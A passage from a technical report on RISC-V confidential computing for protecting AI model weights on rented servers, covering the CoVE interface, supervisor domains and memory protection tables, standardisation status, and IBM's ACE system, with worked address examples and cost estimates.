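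Sahita and colleagues refer designers to the draft RISC-V Security Model for requirements on confidentiality, integrity and replay. RISC-V International chartered the group writing it to produce a threat model, followed by security requirements and recommendations for whole platforms. A complete revised draft was ready for review early in 2025, and in August it was in freeze review, the stage before a specification's text becomes fixed. The Model covers platforms, so it does not add an encryption engine or a standard key format to the instruction set.

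Work on multi-key memory encryption is at an earlier stage. At the end of November 2025, the *Tech Journal* noted that the security group was analysing the threat models in more depth, but gave no conclusions. *Crypto SIG* (2026), a review by RISC-V International's cryptography group, adds that the work was progressing mainly under the security committee. The cryptography group was to advise on algorithms and planned to analyse the remaining gaps during 2026.

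RISC-V International's standard for complete servers, *Server Platform Hardware Rules*, requires a separate hardware root of trust, a security chip called a TPM, and secure boot. None of its security rules mentions memory encryption, although server chips must also follow a separate specification. Arm, by contrast, added requirements for memory encryption contexts, its form of multi-key encryption, to its confidential-computing platform document in 2023, according to the revision history in *RME System Architecture* (2025).

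Two servers can therefore both implement CoVE and run the same confidential VM, while only one encrypts its memory. Even if both encrypt it, it's possible that only one detects replay. A buyer has to ask each maker which attacks the memory protection covers, whether it covers all the memory a confidential VM can use, and whether different VMs get different keys. The buyer also has to ask whether the chip can divide its cache, since this may vary too.

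The buyer should also ask which protections are on by default. *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, a 2026 talk at the software conference FOSDEM, described automated tests of eight commercial processors from three vendors. A bug in one of them, T-Head's XuanTie C910, let unprivileged programs write directly to physical memory. The speakers found that the RISC-V specification provides strong tools such as PMP but that chip makers consistently choose insecure defaults.

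The company with the AI model should at least require memory encryption, and send the key only if the attestation report shows that the encryption is on.

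## The CoVE interface for confidential virtual machines

Keystone and most of the other designs so far protect a single program that must be prepared for its enclave. A program in a confidential VM needs much less preparation because it brings its own operating system. Michaud and colleagues describe virtual machines as the only technology that can package complex software tied to a particular operating system without changing it.

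In return, the tenant has to trust the whole guest operating system. Its drivers are a particular worry because most driver authors assume that devices aren't malicious, but here an untrusted host supplies the devices.

CoVE, the Confidential VM Extension, is RISC-V International's draft standard for running confidential VMs. It mainly defines the calls between software components, so that the same Linux code can work with different security managers.

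### The host, the two managers and the guest

In CoVE's main deployment model, four pieces of software share the machine:

- The host hypervisor, typically Linux with its built-in hypervisor KVM, runs in HS-mode. It allocates memory, schedules processors and manages devices for every VM, but it is outside the trusted computing base.
- The TEE security manager (TSM) also runs in HS-mode, in memory that the host cannot access. It checks the host's decisions about confidential VMs.
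- The root domain security manager (RDSM) runs in M-mode and switches each hart between the host and the TSM. In their original CoVE paper, Sahita and colleagues call it the TSM-driver.
- The TEE virtual machine (TVM) is the confidential VM itself, with its guest operating system in VS-mode and its applications in VU-mode.

The TSM has no scheduler and does not handle timer interrupts, so the host keeps control of the harts and a TVM cannot occupy one forever. Sahita and colleagues want to stop a TVM from disabling its host, but they do not try to guarantee that the host will run it.

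Ortiz describes how a request from the host reaches the TSM:

1. The host executes ECALL, and the hart traps to the RDSM.
2. The RDSM changes a register that selects which memory the hart may use.
3. The RDSM enters the TSM with an MRET instruction.
4. When the TSM has finished, it calls the RDSM, which reverses the change and returns to the host.

Every request from the host passes through M-mode twice, while a TVM's own calls go straight to the TSM. This arrangement keeps the complicated work of managing page tables out of M-mode.

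### Two translations with different owners

A TVM's memory accesses go through two page tables. The guest operating system writes the first, called the VS-stage table. In an ordinary VM the hypervisor writes the second, the G-stage table, but in CoVE the TSM writes it. The table below traces a guest program's read of virtual address 0x10000A40, with 4 KiB pages.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
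|---|---|---|
| VS-stage | Virtual address 0x10000A40 becomes guest physical address 0x80203A40 | The guest operating system, in the TVM's own memory |
| G-stage | Guest physical address 0x80203A40 becomes physical address 0x240007A40 | The TSM, in its confidential memory |
| Final hardware check | The hart confirms that it may use the page at 0x240007000 | The RDSM |

If the host controlled the G-stage table, it could attack the guest without reading its memory. *Software-defined SEV for Confidential VMs Based on the Delegation Architecture in RISC-V*, by Matsushita and Kourai, describes two such attacks. The host could redirect a guest address to a different physical page, so that the guest ran code or used data of the host's choosing. It could also map two guest addresses to the same physical page, so that sensitive data the guest wrote to one also appeared at the other.

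The host still writes its own page tables and can point them at a TVM's memory, but the final hardware check blocks the access.

### Three groups of calls

| Group | Who calls whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| COVH | Host to TSM | Convert and reclaim memory; build, run and destroy TVMs |
| COVG | TVM to TSM | Share memory, register emulated devices, allow or deny interrupts, obtain measurements and attestation evidence |
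| COVI | Host to TSM | Connect a TVM to the interrupt hardware and deliver interrupts to it |

The *riscv-cove 0.0.0* library on Docs.rs, which follows the draft's chapters, lists 20 COVH calls and 11 COVG calls. The caller puts the ID of the group (COVH or COVG) in one register and the call's number in another. Each ID is the group's name in ASCII, so COVH is 0x434F5648.

COVI prevents a host from disrupting a guest with interrupts the guest does not expect. RISC-V's newer interrupt hardware records a VM's pending interrupts in an "interrupt file". Once the host has bound a file to a TVM, only trusted software can change the file, and the host must ask the TSM to deliver each interrupt. CoVE denies all external interrupts by default, and the guest uses COVG to allow the ones it needs.

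The first Linux prototype was less strict. In April 2023, Atish Patra and Rajnesh Kanwal of the chip company Rivos published it as a series of 48 patches. To keep the code simple, the prototype's guest allowed every interrupt at boot, according to the cover letter quoted in *RISC-V CoVE support* (de Dinechin, 2023). The patches are still useful because they show what the host has to do at each stage of a TVM's life.

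### Building a TVM

The host first queries the TSM for the number of pages it needs for its records of a TVM and of each virtual processor. The host then selects some ordinary pages and calls `convert_pages`, which makes them confidential, and the host can no longer use them.

However, a hart may still have an old translation for one of these pages in its TLB, which the host could use to read the page after a TVM stores secrets there. The host therefore calls `global_fence` once and `local_fence` on every hart to clear the old translations. *Add a barebone CoVE implementation* (Patra, 2023) converts several groups of pages before running a single set of fences, so it doesn't have to interrupt every hart for each group. A hostile host could skip a hart, so the TSM must not use the pages until every hart has run the fence.

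The host then calls `create_tvm` and donates 16 KiB for the top level of the G-stage table and pages for the TSM's records. It donates more pages for the table's lower levels. The TSM must confirm that all these pages are confidential and unused. If the host could still write to them, it could redirect the guest's memory accesses at any time.

Patra's patch donates 4 MiB for page tables, which can map at most 2 GiB in 4 KiB pages. The 140 GiB model server from the earlier examples would need about 280 MiB of page tables with 4 KiB pages, or about 560 KiB with 2 MiB pages.

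The host then uses three calls to fill in the TVM's memory:

- `add_tvm_memory_region` reserves a range of guest addresses for confidential memory. The TSM then rejects ordinary pages in that range, so the host cannot insert a page that it can read.
- `add_tvm_measured_pages` loads the guest's initial software. A patch on the Linux kernel mailing list shows that the host supplies a source address, a confidential destination and a guest address. The TSM adds the contents to the TVM's measurement. If the host has tampered with the guest's kernel, the measurement will not match the one the owner expects.
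- `add_tvm_zero_pages` adds empty memory. The TSM makes sure that the pages contain only zeros, so the host cannot plant data in them.

The TSM also tracks the owner of each confidential page, so the host cannot map one page into two TVMs or twice into the same TVM.

For each virtual processor, the host calls `create_tvm_vcpu` and donates confidential pages, where the TSM saves the processor's registers. Finally, `finalize_tvm` sets the address at which the guest starts, completes the measurement, and changes the TVM's state from "initializing" to "runnable".

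After this point, Patra's code rejects attempts to add memory regions or virtual processors. A hostile host could delete that check from its copy of Linux, so the TSM has to enforce the rule too. Otherwise, the host might add a virtual processor that starts at an unexpected place in the guest's code, and the completed measurement would not reveal it.

### Running a virtual processor

To run the guest, the host chooses a virtual processor and calls `run_tvm_vcpu`. The TSM loads the guest's registers and enters the guest. Patra explains in a later patch that the host doesn't save or restore any registers for this switch because the TSM does.

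The guest runs until the host must handle an event, such as a timer interrupt or an access to missing memory. This interruption is called an exit. The TSM saves the guest's registers in confidential memory and writes the reason for the exit into memory it shares with the host. If the TSM left the guest's registers in place, the host could read an encryption key from them or change the result of a calculation.

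Some exits let the host emulate a device. The guest registers the device's addresses with the COVG call `add_mmio_region`, and the TSM then forwards reads and writes at those addresses to the host. Because the guest has to register the addresses, the host cannot pass off a range of private memory as a device and receive the guest's writes to it.

Other exits occur when the guest uses part of its memory for the first time. The host converts a page, runs the fences and adds the page to the TVM, and the guest retries the access. The 2023 prototype mapped memory this way, one 4 KiB page at a time. A guest would need about 36.7 million such exits to fill 140 GiB. The cover letter says this method has a high overhead and suggests keeping a pool of pages that the host has already converted.

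Each of these exits also reveals to the host which page the guest used, and the host can cause more exits later. *Add COVH invalidate, validate, promote, demote and remove APIs* (Kanwal, 2023) describes a call that makes pages temporarily unavailable without the guest's involvement. When the guest next uses one of those pages, the host receives a page fault. Sanctum's monitor prevents this by requiring the enclave's consent. Sahita and colleagues list page-fault tracking among the threats to CoVE, but the call Kanwal describes appears to leave it possible.

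### Sharing a page with the host

A TVM's disk and network traffic normally passes through the host, which cannot read confidential memory. The guest therefore copies its data into a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory shared with the host, and must encrypt anything secret first.

The guest asks for shared memory with the COVG call `share_memory_region`, and the TSM passes the request to the host. If the TVM is already using the page, Kanwal's host code changes it as follows:

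1. `tvm_invalidate_pages` makes the page unavailable to the guest.
2. `tvm_fence` begins clearing old translations. The host forces the TVM's other virtual processors to exit, and the TSM flushes their translations.
3. `tvm_remove_pages` removes the page from the G-stage table. CoVE allows this only after the first two steps.
4. `reclaim_pages` turns the page back into ordinary memory.
5. When the guest next uses the address, `add_tvm_shared_pages` maps the page as shared.

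Without the fence, another of the guest's virtual processors could keep using its old translation and write private data to a page that the host can now read. The TSM also has to confirm that the guest requested the change. Without this check, the host could put a readable page at an address where the guest expects private memory.

To end the sharing, the guest calls `unshare_memory_region`. The host invalidates the page, runs the fence and removes the page. When the guest next accesses that memory, the host supplies a fresh confidential page, so nothing the host wrote in the buffer ends up in private memory.

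### Taking the memory back

The host ends a TVM with `destroy_tvm`. It can then give the confidential pages to another TVM, or call `reclaim_pages` to use them as ordinary memory. Trusted software must clear the pages before either use, since they may still hold the model's weights. The 2025 white paper by Sahita and colleagues includes this clearing in the procedure for moving memory between domains.

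The pages that hold the virtual processors' registers stay confidential until the TVM is destroyed. Patra's patch goes through the other pages one by one. According to a comment in the code, this makes destroying a TVM slow, and the pages could instead be reclaimed in the background or kept ready for the next TVM.

### Three deployment models

CoVE allows the TSM and the host to run at different privilege levels. Matsushita and Kourai describe three arrangements:

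| Model | TSM | Host hypervisor | What protects the TSM and TVMs from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HS-mode | HS-mode, alongside the TSM | A memory protection table that hardware checks |
| 2 | HS-mode | VS-mode, as a guest of the TSM | The TSM's G-stage page tables |
| 3 | M-mode | HS-mode | PMP |

Model 1 is the arrangement described so far. It lets the host run almost as it would on an ordinary machine, but it needs new hardware. According to the 2025 documentation of shadowfax, an open-source project for RISC-V confidential computing, no processor yet had stable support for the table.

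Model 2 works on any processor with the hypervisor extension, because the TSM can control the host's memory as it controls a guest's. The host's ordinary VMs then have to run as virtual machines inside a virtual machine. The 2023 cover letter warned that this might be slower, but the effect had not yet been measured. To reduce traps, the TSM shares an area of memory with the host, which the host can use to read and set its hypervisor registers.

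Model 3 suits small systems because it needs only PMP and the hypervisor extension. Like Komodo, it uses PMP only to separate confidential memory from the rest and relies on page tables to separate the TVMs, so it avoids Keystone's limit on the number of enclaves. The drawback is that the whole TSM runs in M-mode, usually beside the vendor's firmware. Ozga and colleagues, whose ACE system follows this model, helped extend CoVE to embedded computers.

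Intel TDX and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) divide trust much as Model 1 does. In TDX, a program called the TDX module fills the TSM's role. It runs in a special processor mode and protects the second-stage page tables for private memory. In CCA, the Realm Management Monitor fills this role, running alongside the untrusted hypervisor, and the hardware checks each access against a table of memory ownership. TDX gives each VM its own memory encryption key, while CoVE leaves encryption to the chip maker. CoVE also lets any organisation write a TSM, whereas Intel supplies the TDX module. A tenant on a RISC-V server must therefore decide which TSM to trust as well as which chip.

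### Salus, Linux and later projects

Rivos wrote the reference TSM, Salus, in Rust and published its source code. In 2023, Salus ran TVMs only under Model 2 and did not fully support the nested virtualization that the host's ordinary VMs need. In 2025, the shadowfax documentation still described Salus as relatively simple and the only open-source TSM available for CoVE.

The Linux series was also an early prototype. It added about 3,200 lines to the kernel, and its developers had tested it only with kvmtool, a small program for starting VMs. They gave instructions for running it on the QEMU emulator. Their list of unfinished work included attestation, large pages, IOMMU support and hardening the guest against a hostile host.

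The kernel's patch tracker lists Kanwal's patch from the series as archived. In October 2023 the industry group RISE named KVM support for CoVE a priority for the first half of 2024. RISE's project page, *LK_02_012* (2023), describes the work of adding this support to Linux as ongoing and gives no kernel version that includes it. The project was still active in August 2025, according to Sahita and colleagues' white paper. The CoVE specification had reached a version 0.7 release candidate by September 2024, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024), and was still in development a year later.

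In *CoVE in Action*, an abstract for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, Cui and He (2026) report running Model 1 from end to end on a RISC-V chip and connecting it to Kata Containers, which runs each container inside its own VM. They used no special hardware, so they probably separated the host from the TSM with PMP, which the white paper also permits. This is the strongest evidence so far that CoVE works outside an emulator, although the abstract gives no performance figures.

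Matsushita and Kourai explored an alternative that leaves the untrusted hypervisor in control of the G-stage table, as AMD's SEV-SNP does. A trusted M-mode module records which VM owns each physical page and at which guest address it belongs. Their design adds a hardware exception that traps to this module after each successful translation that follows a TLB miss, and the module checks the translation against its records.

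This approach detected the redirection and double-mapping attacks described earlier. But on QEMU, a protected VM took 5.5 times as long to boot as an ordinary one, and its performance fell by 5% to 90%. Real hardware would give different figures, but the design would still have to trap whenever the TLB lacked a translation. CoVE avoids these traps because the TSM checks each mapping once, when the host asks for it.

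## Supervisor domains and memory protection tables

In CoVE's main deployment model, the untrusted host and the TSM run in the same privilege mode and take turns on the same harts. PMP can keep them apart as long as the confidential memory fits in a few address ranges. But a host that converts pages whenever a guest needs more memory soon scatters confidential pages across physical memory. RISC-V International is therefore drafting a specification for a hardware-checked table that can set permissions for every page. The draft, called SmMTT, includes extensions that number the isolated environments (Smsdid), add the table (Smmpt) and separate interrupts (Smsdia).

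### Domains and their manager

A supervisor domain is a supervisor-mode environment with its own physical memory, isolated from other such environments on the same machine. It can contain a plain operating system, or a hypervisor with its guests. Under CoVE, the host and its ordinary VMs form one domain, while the TSM and all the TVMs form another.

Each domain has a numeric supervisor domain identifier (SDID). When a hart starts running a domain, the RDSM writes the SDID and the location of the domain's memory protection table (MPT) into the hart's `mmpt` register. The layout below comes from Pathak (2026), in *[RFC PATCH v2 2/5] mpt*, a patch that adds the table to the OpenSBI firmware and follows version 0.49 of the draft.

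| Bits of `mmpt` | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 63–60 | Mode | Zero for no table, or the table's format |
| 57–52 | SDID | The domain's number |
| 43–0 | Page number | Where the table starts in memory |

A single write to this register replaces the hart's permissions for all of memory. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, the SDID extends the numbers that processors already use to identify VMs and address spaces. A hart should therefore be able to keep both domains' translations in its TLB, whereas Keystone's monitor must flush the TLB at every switch.

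Another register, `msdcfg`, holds a domain's settings for interrupts, debugging and tracing. The RDSM can forbid external debugging for each domain separately, so that a debugger can't copy a model's weights out of a protected domain. Sahita and colleagues require the attestation report to include this setting.

Every domain must trust the RDSM. The MPT does not apply to M-mode, so the draft does not solve the problem of vendor firmware sharing that mode. Pathak's patches make the RDSM part of the OpenSBI firmware.

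### A memory access from start to finish

In the previous section, a guest program read virtual address 0x10000A40, which the guest's page table and then the TSM's G-stage table translated to physical address 0x240007A40. On a chip with Smmpt, the hart then looks up that physical address in the current domain's MPT, which contains only permissions, so the address stays the same.

The MPT also covers the hart's reads of both page tables from memory, as Liu, in *[RFC PATCH 0/5] target/riscv*, explains. PMP still applies. If the MPT forbids an access, the hart traps to the RDSM.

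AMD's SEV-SNP has a comparable check. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the processor walks the guest's page table, then the hypervisor's, and then looks up the physical page in a reverse map table. Each entry in that table also records the guest address where the page belongs, so the processor can detect if the hypervisor maps it elsewhere. An MPT entry doesn't record this address, so CoVE relies on the TSM to write the G-stage table correctly.

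AMD processors do not check a hypervisor's reads of a guest's private pages, because encryption already hides their contents. A RISC-V chip may have no memory encryption, so the MPT has to block reads as well as writes.

### The format of the table

The MPT is a tree of tables, much like a page table. In the Smmpt52 format, which covers 52-bit physical addresses, the tree has four levels. Each table has 512 eight-byte entries and fills one 4 KiB page.

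An entry either points to a table at the next level down or is a leaf that holds permissions. A leaf has sixteen three-bit permission fields, so it covers sixteen pages or larger blocks.

| Level | Address bits that select the entry | One entry covers | One permission field covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (root) | 51–43 | 8 TiB | 512 GiB |
| 2 | 42–34 | 16 GiB | 1 GiB |
| 1 | 33–25 | 32 MiB | 2 MiB |
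| 0 | 24–16 | 64 KiB | 4 KiB |

In each field, read permission adds 1, write adds 2 and execute adds 4. A value of 3 therefore allows reading and writing, 7 allows all three and 0 allows none. The draft reserves 2 and 6, which would allow writing without reading. A missing entry also means no access.

For the address 0x240007A40, the hart reads entry 0 of the root table, entry 0 at level 2, entry 288 at level 1 and entry 0 at level 0. Bits 15 to 12 of the address are 7, so the hart uses field 7 of the last entry, in bits 29 to 31. If the field contains 3, the read goes ahead. The same field in the host's MPT contains 0, which blocks the host.

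Smmpt43 drops the top level and covers 8 TiB, enough for most servers, while Smmpt64 adds a fifth level and covers every 64-bit address. All three formats let software mark 32 neighbouring entries as one 2 MiB block with a single permission. This presumably lets the hart cache one result for the whole block, but the table stays the same size because software still writes all 32 entries.

### A table for 140 GiB

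The 140 GiB model server from the earlier examples needs one eight-byte entry for every 64 KiB if the RDSM sets permissions for 4 KiB pages:

- 140 GiB ÷ 64 KiB = 2,293,760 entries
- 2,293,760 × 8 bytes = 17.5 MiB, or 4,480 tables at level 0

If the memory is contiguous and starts on a 16 GiB boundary, the upper levels take another eleven tables, or 44 KiB. The G-stage page tables for the same memory need about 280 MiB, sixteen times as much as the memory protection tables, because each G-stage entry covers only one page.

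With 2 MiB blocks, the permissions fit in the level 1 tables, and the whole tree takes 44 KiB. Each domain has its own MPT, so the host's table also needs fine-grained permissions wherever confidential pages are mixed with the host's pages. On a machine with 256 GiB of memory, a table with permissions for every 4 KiB page takes about 32 MiB per domain, so memory use is not a serious objection to the design.

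### Moving a page between domains

When the host converts a page to confidential memory, the page has to leave one domain's table and enter another's. Sahita and colleagues describe the procedure, which for the page at 0x240007000 works as follows:

1. **Revoke.** The RDSM writes 0 to the page's field in the host's table.
2. **Fence.** Each hart that may have cached the old permission runs the `mfence.pa` instruction. Its operands can limit the fence to one physical address, one domain or both.
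3. **Clear.** Trusted software overwrites the page, so that nothing passes from one domain to the other.
4. **Grant.** The RDSM writes the new permission to the confidential domain's table.

The fence has to come before trusted software clears the page, as well as before the grant. Otherwise the host could use an old TLB entry to write to the page after it was cleared.

The RDSM can move memory in units of 4 KiB, 2 MiB or 1 GiB. Converting 140 GiB takes about 36.7 million field changes with the smallest unit but only 140 with the largest, if the memory is aligned. For large batches, the draft has a second instruction, `minval.pa`, which discards old permissions without also ordering the memory accesses around it.

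Two domains can also share memory, for example as a bounce buffer. Each domain has its own entry for the shared pages, so one can be given write access and the other only read access.

Pathak's code implements parts of this procedure. The function that removes memory from a domain writes the zero, but it runs the fence only on the hart that called it and doesn't clear the memory. The function that adds memory doesn't check whether another domain still has access to it. A complete RDSM would have to add these steps. The code also records at most 32 regions per domain, which suits a memory division fixed at boot better than CoVE's page-by-page conversions.

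### Separating interrupts

A network card that belongs to the confidential domain may finish a transfer while the host is running on the hart. Without special hardware, the card's interrupt goes to the RDSM, which has to identify the interrupt's domain and forward it there. This is slow for a busy device.

Smsdia gives each domain its own section of the interrupt controller, with one interrupt file for the domain's operating system or hypervisor and optional files for guests. When the RDSM starts a domain on a hart, it also selects that domain's section. The hart then responds to that domain's interrupts directly and ignores those waiting for other domains.

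The RDSM can have the hart alert it when an interrupt arrives for a domain that is not running, and then decide whether to switch to that domain. Ortiz points out that the MPT prevents the host from changing another domain's interrupt settings, because the interrupt controller's registers have physical addresses like ordinary memory.

### What the extra lookups cost

The TLB can store the result of an MPT lookup with the translation, so the hart reads the table only after a TLB miss. But a miss can be slow, because every page-table read needs its own MPT lookup.

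*Accelerating Extra Dimensional Page Walks for Confidential Computing* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts these reads for a two-level permission table. After a TLB miss, an ordinary program on a processor with three-level page tables makes four memory reads, three for page tables and one for the data. Checking each of these takes two more reads, for a total of twelve. The last column of the table extends the paper's method to the four levels of Smmpt52. All figures assume 4 KiB pages and no caching.

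| Where the program runs | No permission table | Two-level table | Smmpt52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the operating system | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Inside a VM | 16 | 48 | 80 |

Most of the extra reads check page tables rather than data. Du and colleagues therefore designed HPMP (hybrid physical memory protection), in which the operating system gathers its page tables in one contiguous region. A PMP-style address range protects that region without memory reads, and the permission table covers everything else. This cuts the twelve reads to six. In a VM, it cuts 48 reads to 24, or to 18 if the guest gathers its page tables too.

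HPMP needs no new registers. A spare bit in a PMP entry's configuration field switches the entry from a fixed permission to a table, and the next entry's address register holds the table's location. The changes to Linux came to about 700 lines.

The team tested the design on two simulated RISC-V cores, running the simulation on programmable chips. On the faster, out-of-order core, a single load that missed the TLB took 39% to 91% longer with a permission table than with PMP. When the TLB already held the translation, there was no difference. The effect on whole programs on that core depended on how often they missed the TLB:

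| Workload | Slowdown with a table, compared with PMP | Average slowdown with HPMP |
|---|---|---|
| Graph processing | 5.2% on average, 9.6% at worst | – |
| Short cloud functions | 5.5% to 20.3% | 3.5% |
| Redis, an in-memory database | 10.8% to 31.8% | 4.5% |

System calls took 39% longer on average with the table. The measurements used a two-level table without a dedicated lookup cache. Smmpt52 has more levels, but a commercial chip would probably have such a cache, so the slowdown could be larger or smaller. The draft also lacks HPMP's shortcut. PMP and the MPT both apply to each access, so a PMP range would not avoid a table lookup. Setting permissions for 1 GiB blocks gives some of the same benefit, because the hart reads two levels instead of four.

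A model server should lose less performance than Redis because it reads its weights largely in order. Reading 140 GiB once takes about 2.3 billion reads of 64-byte lines. With 4 KiB pages and no caching, the server would miss the TLB 36.7 million times, and each miss would add up to 64 MPT reads, which could double the total. With 2 MiB units in both the page tables and the MPT, it would miss 71,680 times, and each miss would add up to 27 reads, for an increase of less than 0.1%. The owner of a large model should therefore require large pages.

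### Reading a boot log

The log in Pathak (2026), in *[RFC PATCH v2 0/5] Add Smsdid and Smmpt supervisor domain protection* shows Linux starting on QEMU with the memory protection table switched on. Its first line gives the mode as Smmpt52, the identifier length as 6 bits and the maximum number of domains as 64 (2^6). The firmware found the length by writing ones to the whole SDID field and reading back which bits stayed set.

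The log then lists one domain, number 0, with nine regions. These are the most informative:

| Start | Size | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0x80000000 | About 1.6 MiB, the firmware | None, locked |
| 0x80000000 | 2 MiB | None |
| 0x10000000 | 4 KiB, a device's registers | Read and write |
| Everything not listed | – | Read, write and execute |

The firmware first allows access to everything, then overrides this for particular regions. The root of the MPT is at 0x80098000, inside the firmware's own region, so the table prevents Linux from changing it.

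A trace in Pathak (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/5] Add Smsdid and Smmpt supervisor domain protection*, confirms two of these rules. QEMU blocked a supervisor-mode read at 0x80010000, inside the firmware, and allowed the kernel to run at 0x80200000, just past the 2 MiB region.

This is good evidence that the format works in software, but PMP could have protected the firmware equally well. The test had only one domain, so it did not show the table separating a host from a TSM. Pathak lists tests with several domains as future work.

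### Sixty-four domains or an unlimited number

The white paper by Sahita and colleagues gives the number of supervisor domains as "unlimited", while the log gives 64. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026) also gives 64 as the target. The practical limit is 64 because that is how many domains can have distinct identifiers at once.

The larger claim makes sense if software reuses the identifiers. The hart finds an MPT through the page number in `mmpt`, so the format does not limit how many tables can exist in memory. The RDSM could share one identifier among several domains in turn, clearing the cached permissions each time. Pathak's code more simply returns a destroyed domain's number to a pool, and does not create a new domain when the pool is empty. Sharing an identifier would be harder for domains with devices, because a device can access memory while its domain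 is not running on any hart.

The limit matters little for CoVE, because all of a TSM's TVMs share one domain. A cloud provider would reach the limit only if it gave every customer a separate domain, perhaps with a different TSM in each.

### How far the standard has got

A RISC-V International specification goes through planning, development, stabilization and freezing before ratification. In August 2025, the white paper described the supervisor domain specification as stable and gave the third quarter of that year as the target for ratification. The organisation missed that target, and its architecture review committee was still reviewing the draft in November, according to its technical log.

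RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* says that a stable specification should change only incrementally, but the supervisor domains specification has changed more than that. Liu (2026), in *[PATCH v8 00/11] target/riscv*, lists the differences between versions 0.3.4 and 0.49, including a reworked entry format, new register numbers and new names for the fence instructions. Ortiz's slides from 2025 show two permission bits per page, whereas the draft now has three.

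Version 0.49 of the draft, which Liu writes as 0.4.9, was the latest in July 2026. Liu's QEMU patches still followed 0.3.4 in May. A QEMU maintainer, replying to Liu (2026), in *[PATCH v6 0/6] target/riscv*, asked for 0.49 because QEMU requires the latest version of any draft. The July patches cover Smsdid and Smmpt. The developers had not yet submitted Smsdia or the table checks for devices.

Between 17 June and 1 July 2026, the technical steering committee voted on one-year extensions for the groups that write these specifications. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* records the results, from 26 eligible voters:

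| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmMTT (supervisor domains) | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| CoVE | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| CoVE-IO (devices for confidential VMs) | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| IOPMP | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Security Model | 21 | 1 | 1 |

The same record, which runs to August 2026, lists no vote that year to freeze or ratify any of these groups' specifications. The committee did approve SPMP, the supervisor-level counterpart of PMP, and RISC-V International's *RISC-V S-level Physical Memory Protection (SPMP)* is now a ratified standard. SPMP separates programs within one domain, so it cannot replace the MPT.

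A chip maker could build the table from version 0.49 today, but a later draft might change the format again and leave the chip incompatible with standard software.

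## IBM's ACE: confidential virtual machines on an existing board

ACE (Assured Confidential Execution) runs confidential VMs using PMP and the hypervisor extension. It does not need the memory protection table that CoVE's main deployment model requires, and whose format may still change. Ozga and colleagues ran ACE on a development board in 2025 and describe this as the first evaluation of VM-based confidential computing on RISC-V hardware. IBM publishes the code as open source and charges no royalties.

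IBM wanted a system that regulators could certify. In *Towards a Formally Verified Security Monitor for VM-based Confidential Computing*, Ozga, Hunt and colleagues (2023) argued that existing confidential computing systems could not be certified for critical uses such as aircraft and infrastructure control. Slides from IBM Research (2024) still listed the cloud, alongside rail and power plants, among the places where an attack could be catastrophic. The 2025 paper narrows the target to mid- to high-end embedded systems, so a rented AI server is outside ACE's intended use. The paper also excludes physical attacks. ACE's design relies on the fact that an embedded system usually runs a few known programs for a long time.

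### One boundary, set at boot

ACE follows CoVE's Model 3, so its TSM runs in M-mode, below the hypervisor. At boot, the TSM divides memory into a confidential region and an ordinary one, and the boundary cannot move until the machine restarts. On IBM's board, the confidential region was the upper half of the 16 GB of memory, and the TSM used two of the chip's eight PMP entries to define it.

The TSM changes the PMP permissions whenever a hart switches between the hypervisor and a TVM, so the hypervisor can never access the confidential region. As in any Model 3 system, page tables separate the TVMs from one another.

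A fixed boundary is easier to reason about because no page ever moves between confidential and non-confidential memory, so ACE does not need the revoke, fence, clear and grant procedure that supervisor domains use. But it wastes memory when the operator misjudges how much confidential memory the TVMs will need. On the 16 GB board, two TVMs that each filled 5 GB could not run together, even if the hypervisor's half were almost empty. An even split of a 256 GiB server would leave 128 GiB on each side, too little for the 140 GiB model server in the earlier examples, so the operator would have to choose a larger confidential region before booting.

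### Promoting a running VM

A CoVE host normally builds a TVM through a long series of calls. In ACE, the hypervisor starts an ordinary VM, and a single call turns it into a TVM:

1. The VM asks for promotion, and the hypervisor forwards the request to the TSM. The hypervisor can also make the request itself.
2. The TSM receives the state of the VM's boot processor and the locations of its page tables, its hardware description and a file of expected measurements from its owner.
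3. The TSM walks the page tables and copies every page that is not all zeros into confidential memory.
4. It measures the copy and compares the result with the owner's file. If they match, the TVM may run.

The measurement reveals any tampering that occurred before promotion, but until then the hypervisor can read everything in the VM, so the owner must not put secrets in the image. The TSM releases secrets to the TVM only after the measurement check.

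ACE adds three calls for managing TVMs: promote, run and destroy. According to Ozga and colleagues, full CoVE has sixteen more for managing page tables and two more for building a TVM in stages. Having fewer calls gives an attacker fewer ways to send bad input, and in ACE a TVM never exists in a half-built state that an attacker could exploit.

ACE's short list of calls also helps against page-fault tracking, which full CoVE appears to leave possible. The hypervisor has no call for withdrawing a page, and the TSM never moves confidential pages to disk.

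Promotion is still the riskiest call, because the TSM has to read page tables that a hostile hypervisor wrote. The hypervisor could include an entry pointing to another TVM's memory, and a TSM that didn't check the entry would copy that memory into a TVM the attacker owns. ACE's code has separate types for confidential and ordinary addresses, and the TSM checks each address as it arrives. A programmer who passed an unchecked address to the copying code would get a compiler error.

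The main drawback of promotion is that nothing can interrupt the TSM, so the hart does no other work until the TSM has finished copying and measuring the VM. Ozga and colleagues accept this because an embedded system can create all its TVMs at start-up. Promoting a VM that already held 140 GiB of weights would be impractical. At an assumed 10 GB per second, copying alone would block a hart for about 15 seconds, and hashing would probably take much longer. The machine would also need room for both copies, and the hypervisor could read the original. As with Keystone, the owner should load the weights after promotion.

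### A token for every page

The TSM must never give the same confidential page to two TVMs. Many systems guard against this by checking a table at run time. ACE, whose TSM is written in Rust, also uses the Rust compiler to guard against it.

Rust gives every value exactly one owner. After a program moves a value from one variable to another, code that tries to use the old variable does not compile. ACE represents ownership of each free block of confidential memory with a small Rust object called a page token, which records the block's address and size.

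Suppose the TSM's page allocator holds a token for a 2 MiB block, and a TVM needs a 4 KiB page. The allocator uses up the large token and creates 512 small ones. It then moves one of them into the object that represents the TVM's page table. The allocator no longer has that token, so it cannot give the page to a second TVM. When the TVM returns its pages, the allocator can merge neighbouring tokens into a larger one.

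Each token takes 9 bytes, whatever the size of its block. A gigabyte divided into 4 KiB pages needs 262,144 tokens, or 2.25 MiB. The model server would need:

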